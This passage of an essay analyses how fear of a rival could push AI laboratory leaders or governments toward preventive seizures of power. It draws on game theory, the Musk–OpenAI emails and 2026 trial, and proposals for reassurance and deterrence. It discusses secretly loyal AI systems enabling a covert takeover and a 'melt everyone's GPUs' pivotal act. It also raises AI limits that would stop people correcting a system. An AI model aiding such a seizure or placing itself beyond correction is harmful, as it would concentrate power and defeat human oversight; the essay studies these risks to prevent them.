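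The comparison is limited because most of these rulers came to power by force in states with weak courts and divided armies. People who lose their jobs at an AI company do not usually have armed followers, and they can sue. But Roessler found that rulers were especially likely to turn on the friends who had helped them win. That is evidence against a claim the laboratory head might make about herself, that friends who trust each other will not behave like enemies.

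### What people do in laboratory games

Historians can't rerun 1914 with a friendlier Russia to see what leaders would have done without the fear, but researchers can change one thing at a time in an experiment. Field draws on laboratory games to explain why von Neumann's prediction failed. A purely selfish player should never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but some people do. People also pay into a common fund when they would earn more by keeping their money. They send money to partners who could keep all of it, and some of those partners send part of it back.

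These results count against the idea that rational people must attack whenever they would benefit. We can learn less from them about fear, because a player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be greedy or may be afraid that the other player is greedy, and the choice looks the same. To isolate fear, an experimenter would have to make attacking costly and unprofitable, then compare players whose opponent can attack them with players whose opponent can't. Someone who attacks only when their opponent can attack them is probably acting in self-defence.

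With the payoffs in Schelling's table, a player should hold back only if the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. A sensible player who expected 40% of people to hold back would therefore still strike, even though 40% is far more than a theory of pure selfishness predicts.

Players in a laboratory also risk only small sums, and the game has no lasting consequences for them. They haven't spent ten years competing with their opponent, and they have no advisers, board or army. Their choices are better evidence about ordinary human impulses than about what the head of a company would do with months to think.

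### From generals and dictators to AI leaders

The rarity of preemptive wars is only weak evidence about AI laboratories. The wars Reiter counted began in short crises between armies that were ready to fight, whereas a laboratory would need months of preparation to seize anything. His explanation for why such wars are rare may apply more widely than his count. If leaders avoid them because they understand how fear can trap them, AI leaders who understand the trap have a better chance of avoiding it.

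The American debate over preventive war is more relevant because of its stakes. For several years, some frightened people thought the United States had a brief chance to make itself permanently safe, and the country let it pass. But the circumstances that helped prevent war then might be missing next time. The advocates of war had to persuade a president, who also heard from cabinet members, allies and critics who disagreed. A chief executive with secretly loyal AI systems would have to persuade almost nobody. A preventive war would also have meant killing enormous numbers of people in full view of the world. If moral aversion stopped it, that aversion might be much weaker towards a seizure that begins with a few changes to a computer system and kills no one on the first day.

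The threat of retaliation helped keep the peace later in the Cold War, when both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike. But such a threat may not deter someone who expects to lose everything anyway. RAND makes this point about enemies of the United States who expect an American attack to overthrow them and so have little to lose by striking first. A laboratory head who expected her rival to imprison her, or to let an unsafe AI kill everyone, would think similarly. Harsh penalties for a failed seizure might deter her less than they would someone who was merely ambitious.

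Leaders also reason from the history they know. After the Second World War, many Western leaders believed they should have confronted Hitler sooner, which made early action against Stalin look wise. Scholars of the Cold War studied 1914 because they feared stumbling into another war. An AI leader who compares her rival to Hitler in 1938 will see more danger in waiting than one who thinks of the generals of 1914 and fears acting in haste. The analogy she chooses may affect her decision more than any evidence about her rival.

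The potential gain is the hardest difference to account for when comparing past attacks with a bid to control AI. Past attackers hoped for territory, security or a few more years in office. None could expect a permanent advantage over everyone else, and leaders who could might not show the restraint that others have long shown. Every leader would also have to hold back year after year. If five AI leaders each had only a 2% chance per year of trying to seize control out of fear, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would try within ten years would be about 64%.

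## What AI leaders have feared about their rivals and what they did about it

Generals and dictators are only a rough guide to how the heads of AI laboratories behave. More direct evidence comes from lawsuits between Elon Musk and OpenAI, which made public years of emails in which the company's founders discussed who might come to control AGI. The founders started OpenAI because they feared that a rival would become a dictator, and less than two years later they were discussing whether one of them might become one.

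### A laboratory to compete with Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

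A month later he proposed that five people govern the project, which was meant to keep AI out of one company's hands. The five were himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. They would use the technology for the good of the world and decide among themselves what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed to the plan.

Musk mainly feared DeepMind, the Google laboratory that Demis Hassabis ran. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he had estimated that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years but might not reach 50%.

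Musk knew that DeepMind had excellent researchers and was making progress, but he gave no evidence in either email that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone. He wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is sensible when recruiting, because the worst result is paying unnecessarily high salaries. But a laboratory head who overestimated the chance of a rival's takeover could decide to strike first on very little evidence.

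OpenAI made a small preemptive move of its own on the day it launched. Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it". He asked to raise pay before the offers arrived, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding researcher's $175,000 salary. Altman was acting on a rumour, but if it had been false, OpenAI would have lost only the money it spent on the raises.

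Founding a competitor took nothing from DeepMind except some possible recruits, and it made a monopoly less likely. Fear of a dictatorship therefore probably helped keep control of AI shared in this case, though the new company also gave DeepMind a rival to race against.

### From fear of Hassabis to fear of Musk

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they began discussing a for-profit company. In July Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI. He commented that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit to government project, with no date for the last step. In August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called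 this "the triggering event" for the company's next step, and six weeks of negotiation followed.

OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his own email about the board, Musk made a milder demand. He wanted the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". As the board grew to 12 or 16 members, his four seats would carry only a third or a quarter of the votes.

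However, all but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new one. On a board of seven, Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority for as long as he liked, despite his promise to give up control. The other founders could have blocked newcomers too, but they would have had no reason to preserve Musk's majority.

Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September, in the email that compared Musk's possible dictatorship with Hassabis's. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They expected him to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary" once the company was close to AGI.

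Sutskever and Brockman faced a commitment problem with Musk. They weren't accusing him of lying, but even if he sincerely intended to give up control, he could later change his mind. In court in 2026, Altman said that Musk had refused to promise in writing to give up long-term control. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made 'hair-raising' demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) reports that Altman also said company founders he had known usually refused to give up power when things were going well.

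Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals. He was considering a run for governor of California at the time. In the nineteen months after Musk's email about DeepMind, OpenAI's founders had questioned the motives of three men who might one day control AGI, two of them their own colleagues.

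Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. He seems to have feared being used, which was reasonable, since his partners had just admitted to thinking too much about their own financial return.

After the talks failed, Elon Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI faced "certain failure relative to Google". He left the following month, and in December he put its chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically. He was badly wrong, since OpenAI's GPT-4 later led its rivals for about a year. His overestimate of Google also supported his plan to put OpenAI inside a company he ran.

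At least one founder, Brockman, rejected winning at any cost in his answer to the January warning. He wanted OpenAI to take a "better red than dead" view and to be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Arthur Compton had taken the same view of the first atomic test. But Brockman's statement of principle was also partly about strategy, since he made it under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

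### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He said they had "stolen a charity" by using his $38 million in early support to build a business that made them rich. OpenAI replied that he had never objected to a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, and that he was now trying to harm a competitor of xAI, the AI company he started in 2023.

At the trial that opened in Oakland in April 2026, Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He said Musk had at one point asked for 90% of the shares. When the others asked what would happen if Musk died, he replied that control might pass to his children.

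Altman also testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that would look wrong at first and prove right later, according to TechRadar's *Au procès OpenAI, Sam Altman dépeint un Elon Musk incapable d’accepter un*. If that is accurate, Musk had something close to the saviour premium. Sutskever gave a more ordinary explanation, that Musk thought his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control of them. Musk's lawyer accused Altman of a "fixation" with being chief executive and questioned him at length about his honesty.

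The verdict settled none of this, because the nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*).

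In a separate case, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). In both cases, Musk and his company took accusations against a feared rival to independent judges, lost, and remained within the law. The laboratory head could also take her suspicions to independent judges.

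### Companies founded by people who left

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that some safety research required the most advanced models, which gave a careful company a reason to build them.

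Anthropic's founders had helped to run OpenAI, the laboratory they were leaving, so they knew much more about it than Musk had known about DeepMind. Their stated worry also differed from Musk's. They wanted AI to be developed more safely, and they didn't claim that Altman was about to make himself a dictator. Anthropic's founding is therefore better evidence that AI leaders believe AI would be safer in their own hands than that they fear a rival will seize control of it.

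Musk had several reasons for starting xAI. In 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to be politically correct, and that he wanted to build one that sought the truth. He also said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023, the same month Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A competitor could easily have read the letter as a request to wait for him to catch up, though he may sincerely have wanted a pause and also wanted a company in case nobody paused.

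Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. By then, distrust of Google had helped produce OpenAI, and distrust or disagreement within OpenAI had helped produce three more laboratories. None of these companies seized political power. Together they made it harder for any one company to dominate, but each had to keep up with the others.

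### The removal and return of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The public statement didn't mention a dictatorship or a rival laboratory. The directors were worried about Altman himself, and they had information from people who worked with him.

At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman while he was a director, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she didn't believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is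 Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Altman said at the trial that he considered himself honest.

The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the decision last. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. The events of 2023 suggest that Musk was partly right, because employees overruled a board by threatening to leave. But they used this power to keep their chief executive, the opposite of the protection Musk had described. The crisis is weak evidence about fear of a rival, but much stronger evidence that formal control of a laboratory can differ from real control. If AI comes to do most of a laboratory's work, its staff will lose the power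 they get from threatening to leave.

### China as the rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries instead of companies in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and would soon lead to superintelligence, which would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to keep a comfortable lead over China so that it would have time to work on safety, and he expected the American government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

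He expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. He inferred this from its industrial capacity, its skill at espionage and the nature of its government, rather than from any leaked plan. He also thought it would be reckless to leave superintelligence to a private start-up. To prevent power from being concentrated in Beijing or in a company boardroom, he proposed concentrating it in Washington, which he trusted more because of its constitutional checks.

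Amodei made a related argument in early 2025, in an essay on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He wrote that if export controls kept millions of advanced chips out of China, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought this lead might become durable because AI could help build better AI. Export controls slow a rival without giving American companies power over anyone, so they are closer to sabotage than to a seizure. But a Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably conclude that the controls were partly meant to secure a lasting American advantage.

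Altman feared authoritarian governments more generally. In his essay *Three Observations* (2025), he presented giving individuals more power as the alternative to a future in which such governments use AI for mass surveillance.

Governments have been blunter. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by describing a race for global dominance in AI. The same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation. Both governments were probably trying to improve their image abroad as well as expressing a fear. Even so, an American promise to win global dominance gives Chinese leaders some reason to fear what Li described.

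Outsiders knew mostly about China's AI capabilities. Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, but that can't show whether China's leaders would use AGI to subjugate anyone. As far as is known, the Chinese and American governments have both responded by racing, and the United States has also restricted exports.

### Altman on the ring of power

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He responded with a blog post comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to "do crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. The ring, from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Altman proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, and working through democratic institutions even when they are slow. In the same post, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman, creador de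 ChatGPT, afirma que “el temor y la ansiedad* (2026), he took pride in having resisted Musk's bid for control and regretted how he had handled the conflict with the old board.

It is unusual for the head of a leading laboratory to say so directly that the prospect of controlling AGI distorts people's behaviour. The claim is also convenient for him, since his main example of someone who wanted too much control was a man suing him.

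In August he again expressed concern that a few powerful companies could dominate AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. In October he told OpenAI's employees about three proposals people in the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*. The company would first build an AI that could improve itself, then use the profits to destroy the chips. Another proposal was to merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese account of his remarks.

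The first of these proposals closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act. Altman's description shows that the idea has reached the top of the industry, but not that anyone there has adopted it. Later in October, an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, presented Altman as opposing the kind of outcome that both proposals would make more likely (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*).

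### How far to trust the record

The emails are valuable because their writers probably didn't expect strangers to read them. But the public sees only what the two sides in a lawsuit had, requested and chose to release. OpenAI's selection has long redactions, and its headings include one about Musk's demand for "absolute control", although he wrote in his email that his control would change quickly. Hassabis was not a party to the case, so the founders' fear of him is much better documented than anything he was planning.

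Public statements need more caution, because expressing fear can help a leader's business. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* points out that Altman has raised billions of dollars largely through his rhetoric about AI. Aschenbrenner announced an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published his essays. Amodei's company benefits if its Chinese competitors can't buy chips. OpenAI even mentioned in its reply to Musk's lawsuit that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, though this has little to do with whether the company broke a promise to a donor.

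None of this proves the fears are false, since someone who sincerely believes a rival is dangerous would also want money to compete.

OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. One way to test that motive is to compare it with private reasoning about a similar act. In October 2022 Altman suggested to the board that OpenAI release a model that anyone could run on a home computer, which seems to serve that aim. In his email, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Altman wanted to act before the start-up Stability did. He argued that the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". It would have given the public a useful tool while leaving OpenAI with fewer competitors.

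Another test is how a leader treats regulators. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* criticises Altman for calling for calm while his company spends money to fight democratic oversight. A leader could oppose a law because it is badly written, but someone who says that no company should control AI ought to be able to name some outside checks he would accept.

Statements are more convincing when they go against the speaker's interests. In their email, Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable" if that would keep Musk as a partner. They also admitted that the prospect of money had stopped them from raising the question of control sooner. People who only wanted power would have been unlikely to write either of these things. The email is probably the best evidence that some insiders sincerely feared a dictatorship,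 and it also shows how easily they had set that fear aside for other interests.

### Whether the same fear could lead further

No AI leader is known to have tried to seize political power to stop a rival. The closest recorded acts are the attempts to control OpenAI, a company that then had about 55 employees. Altman was interested in becoming governor, but by running for election.

This is only slightly reassuring. Nobody could have taken over a country with the AI of 2017 or 2023, so a leader willing to do it would have behaved the same as one who would never consider it. A secretly loyal AI system would also leave no public record if it worked as intended.

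With the usual numbers, the same fear could later lead to a more extreme act. Suppose shared control is worth 100 to a laboratory head and a rival's rule is worth 0, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will end shared control. Founding a competing company would halve that chance and lower her payoff by 1. This is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 2%, so she founds the company. She doesn't attempt a seizure, because at 80% odds of success her strike threshold is 32%. If better AI later made her certain of success, the threshold would fall to 10%, and she would be on the edge of seizing power even though she was no more afraid than before.

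The history of OpenAI gives some support to the idea that control matters more to AI leaders once AGI seems more achievable. Musk demanded control just after a technical success that he called a triggering event. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had not seriously considered the consequences of success before, because it had seemed "hubristic" to do so. But the company was also negotiating over billions of dollars at the time, and founders of ordinary companies fight over shares and board seats when that much money is involved.

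Starting a company is also morally very different from overthrowing a government, and many people who would do the first would refuse to do the second, however likely it was to succeed. It is also mildly encouraging that Musk left OpenAI when he couldn't have control, and that three of the four directors who dismissed Altman gave up their seats when their decision failed.

But almost everyone who lost one of these contests could build AI elsewhere. Musk had Tesla and later xAI, Amodei started Anthropic, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Each had time to compete because no laboratory was about to pull permanently ahead. A leader who believed that a rival was months from a decisive lead wouldn't have time to compete by founding a company. She would have to rely on courts, governments and agreements between laboratories. If she thought those had failed too, the founders' past restraint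 would be a poor guide to what she would do.

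## Whether rivals can reassure or restrain each other

Musk told his partners in 2017 that his control of OpenAI would change quickly, and they didn't believe him. If he could have convinced them, they would have had much less to fear. The laboratory head would also have less reason to seize control if her rival could convince her that he wouldn't use superior power to subjugate anyone.

Such reassurance can lower q by convincing her that he is less likely to take control, and it can raise R by convincing her that his rule would be bearable. With the usual numbers and an 80% chance of success, her strike threshold is 32%. If she valued his rule at 50 instead of 0, the threshold would double to 64%.

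### Promises from a country about to dominate

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if its AI were about to become far better than theirs. They say those adversaries most fear "trampling," meaning that America would use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival as countries. Restraint, in their sense, means choosing not to trample anyone even when it would be easy. It doesn't require America to give up its lead or stop building powerful AI.

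Most of their proposals concern the American government, although companies are building the AI, partly because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. According to a study they cite, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as a sign of American state power. They argue that America should give up the option of trampling its adversaries out of self-interest, because keeping it isn't worth the risk of a preventive war.

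One obstacle to such a promise is the commitment problem, because a shift in power could weaken the penalty for breaking it. A fine of $100 billion would hurt a country now but might be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy many times over.

Another obstacle to reassurance is what Patell and Guest call a type shift, a change in who holds power or in what they want. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may come to want domination once it becomes possible. Sutskever and Brockman had a similar worry about Musk.

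### Four ways to pay for credibility

An aggressive government can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, so a promise alone is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. A costly signal is an action with drawbacks large enough to reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
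| Tying hands | Later | Only a government that breaks its promise | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | Any government that sends the signal | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later | Any government that sends the signal | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | In the end, only a government that breaks its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

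They test each kind in a model of a leading country and a frightened rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive leader can then gain V by exploiting that advantage, while a restrained leader would gain nothing.

Sunk and instalment costs fail to reassure a rival in this model because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a war than a restrained one does. Suppose the leader would lose c = 20 in a war and gain V = 100 from dominating its rival. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to prevent the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and dominate its rival afterwards. Any signal costly enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained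 one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader bear these costs.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive leader would still come out 70 ahead by breaking its word. With a penalty of 100 or more, it would have no reason to. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of leader it faced, because both would make the promise to avoid an attack, but it wouldn't need to know. (An aggressive leader would refuse to promise only if it preferred an immediate war both to paying the penalty and to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expected the rival to catch up.)

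A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to benefit. Other governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but this matters little to a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant is less appealing than being prosperous and admired, but they doubt it would be large enough.

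A deposit doesn't rely on angry voters. America could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If America abused its power, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit could last indefinitely because America could keep using the chips, whereas a government that deposited money until a fixed date could wait to get it back before abusing its power. A dominant America might retake the chips by force, but it would have to overpower the host at the same time as its victim. The chips might also be worth little compared with ruling the world. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that America would accept such an arrangement today, and aren't sure that it should.

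### Taking the option of domination away

A stronger form of reassurance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling impossible. It could limit what AI systems are able to do, for example by preventing them from designing new kinds of weapons. It could also limit what they are willing to do, so that they would refuse to help attack another country no matter who gave the order.

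Developers can't yet provide either guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with a model's weights can undo this training cheaply. A rival would also have to verify that every known system has the promised limits and that no secret systems exist without them. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

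Even a guarantee that held for today's AI might not last. Research on materials or medicine could produce something useful in war, and an AI that refused to attack anyone might help build a new AI that would. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits. That would be dangerous if the first generation's goals were slightly wrong, because people might be unable to correct them. Someone could also use the same method to make much worse principles permanent.

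The limits could instead be built into the weapons. An "active shield", an idea Patell and Guest take from Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A weapon that shuts down inside another country's borders would be easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location.

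Another possibility is a mechanism that cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects that their owner has struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

Governments could take more ordinary steps sooner. They could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer intends its AI to behave. They could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the United States could give Congress more say over the use of force. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might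 not have covered an attack by AI-controlled weapons that ended within hours.

Each of these steps would be a weak signal on its own, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. They also warn that attempts to reassure a rival could alarm it instead. For example, if the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons invented by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were close.

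### Why doubt makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest find that restraint is hardest to make credible when a rival is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. Real governments are unlikely to be so sure. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America is close to it, or that America would abuse it.

In their appendix, the rival holds back as long as its estimate of the chance of being trampled is no more than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If a war would do it 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20%. If it is certain that America will become dominant, American promises have to convince it that a dominant America would be no more than 20% likely to trample it. But suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and,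 if so, a 60% chance that America will get one. It then puts the chance of American dominance at only 30%, and will hold back even if it thinks a dominant America would be up to 67% likely to trample it, so modest reassurance might be enough.

A rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs less reassurance, because the promise has to last only until then.

The chance that a restrained government might later become aggressive doesn't by itself undermine the tying-hands result, although the same appendix claims it can. In that result the penalty is already large enough to stop an aggressive government, so it would also stop a restrained one that became aggressive. The promise would fail if the new leaders wanted dominance more than the penalty allowed for, or if the rival had been relying on the old leaders' good character. A rival is therefore safer relying on a large penalty than on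 a leader's good reputation.

Doubt reassures rivals only when it is about whether anyone can dominate. Doubt about what a rival is doing in secret can alarm them instead, as Sarah Kreps argued about the period before AGI. If AI keeps improving, doubts about whether domination is possible may fade, making reassurance harder just as it becomes more urgent. A government that waited until its lead was obvious to offer reassurance might not be believed.

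### Denial, punishment and reward

Rivals who can't trust each other's promises may still be able to discourage each other from attacking. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this, and notes that they could apply to AI companies attacking one another as well as to states. Denial uses defences, concealment or spare capacity to make an attack likely to fail. Punishment harms the attacker even if the attack works. Positive inducements make peace more attractive, for example through technology exchanges that continue only while both sides behave.

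Each of these methods changes a different input to the laboratory head's threshold, which starts at 32%. If denial cuts her chance of success from 80% to 50%, the threshold rises to 65%. If a harsher punishment lowers the value of a failed bid from −20 to −100, it rises to 48%. If inducements raise the value of shared control from 100 to 120, it rises to 43%. The sizes of these changes are arbitrary, so the results don't show which method is best. Punishment has less effect on someone who is confident of winning. At a 95% chance of success, the same harsher punishment raises the threshold only from 15.5% to 19.5%.

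Mueller points out problems with defending against attacks, threatening punishment, and offering inducements. The defender pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. If an attack costs almost nothing, even a small chance of success may make it worth trying. A government can't punish sabotage that it can't trace. Inducements depend on reputations, which change slowly, and a government can withdraw what it offers. Yet ignoring inducements is risky, because a desperate state may attack even when its prospects are poor, as Japan did in 1941.

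The methods can also interfere with one another. Hiding data centres protects them but makes a rival more suspicious. Sharing technology may reduce the rival's hostility while making it a more capable attacker. The ability to retaliate is also an ability to attack. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in spare capacity and in better ways to trace attacks, since neither gives a rival much to fear.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy to replace the threats of sabotage behind mutual assured AI malfunction. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. America would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and, most importantly, make its society more resilient. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape retaliation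 by striking first, and that a standing threat of preventive sabotage reverses this logic.

Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If AI gets better at programming long before it gets better at biology or military strategy, no single breakthrough will give anyone total control, and governments will have time to adapt. The plan would work much less well if automated research produced three years of progress in four months, which Davidson thinks is 40% likely. A country couldn't keep up with a rival advancing that fast merely by investing steadily, and it couldn't rebuild its power grid in time. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act dangerously if they expected a sudden change, but he sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders currently do.

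Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also relies on resilience. In the RAND podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where staying afloat matters more than finishing first. They take the name from nuclear planning, in which a force that could "ride out" an attack didn't have to respond at once. Their model is the change from the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both had weapons that would survive one. Leaders could then safely wait a day before deciding whether a warning was real.

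Chinese promises would help Mazarr's plan somewhat, but defences and spare capacity would be useful even without them. The equivalent for the laboratory head would be a country whose courts, army and power supply could keep working after a rival's first move. She could then treat an ambiguous warning as a reason to investigate.

### What inspection gives away

Inspection might calm a laboratory head whose rival has become secretive. If inspectors found no hidden preparations, she would think it less likely that he was planning to seize control. But they might also discover that he was eight months ahead when she had guessed two. She would then have less motive for preemption but a new motive for prevention, because she would fear what he could soon do. When states inspect each other, inspectors might also learn which facilities would be easiest to attack.

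In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread across the economy. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans that would also reveal a great deal else. States found nuclear inspections easier to accept because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces.

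Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel could help governments monitor one another's weapons, but someone could still hide a secret loyalty in an ordinary commercial system. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no major power will get far ahead, so their proposal is designed for a world where states have fairly little fear of a rival moving first.

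A government can't prove to a rival that its AI industry is complying with an agreement if it doesn't know itself. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Sytsma and Moon model two countries that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, until AGI arrives, each repeatedly chooses whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, mutual restraint depends on domestic measures such as registers of computing power, licences and audits. The country that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible, so it can make sense to help a rival pay for its oversight. Each country may also neglect oversight because it doubts that the other will bother, leaving both unable to prove that they are complying.

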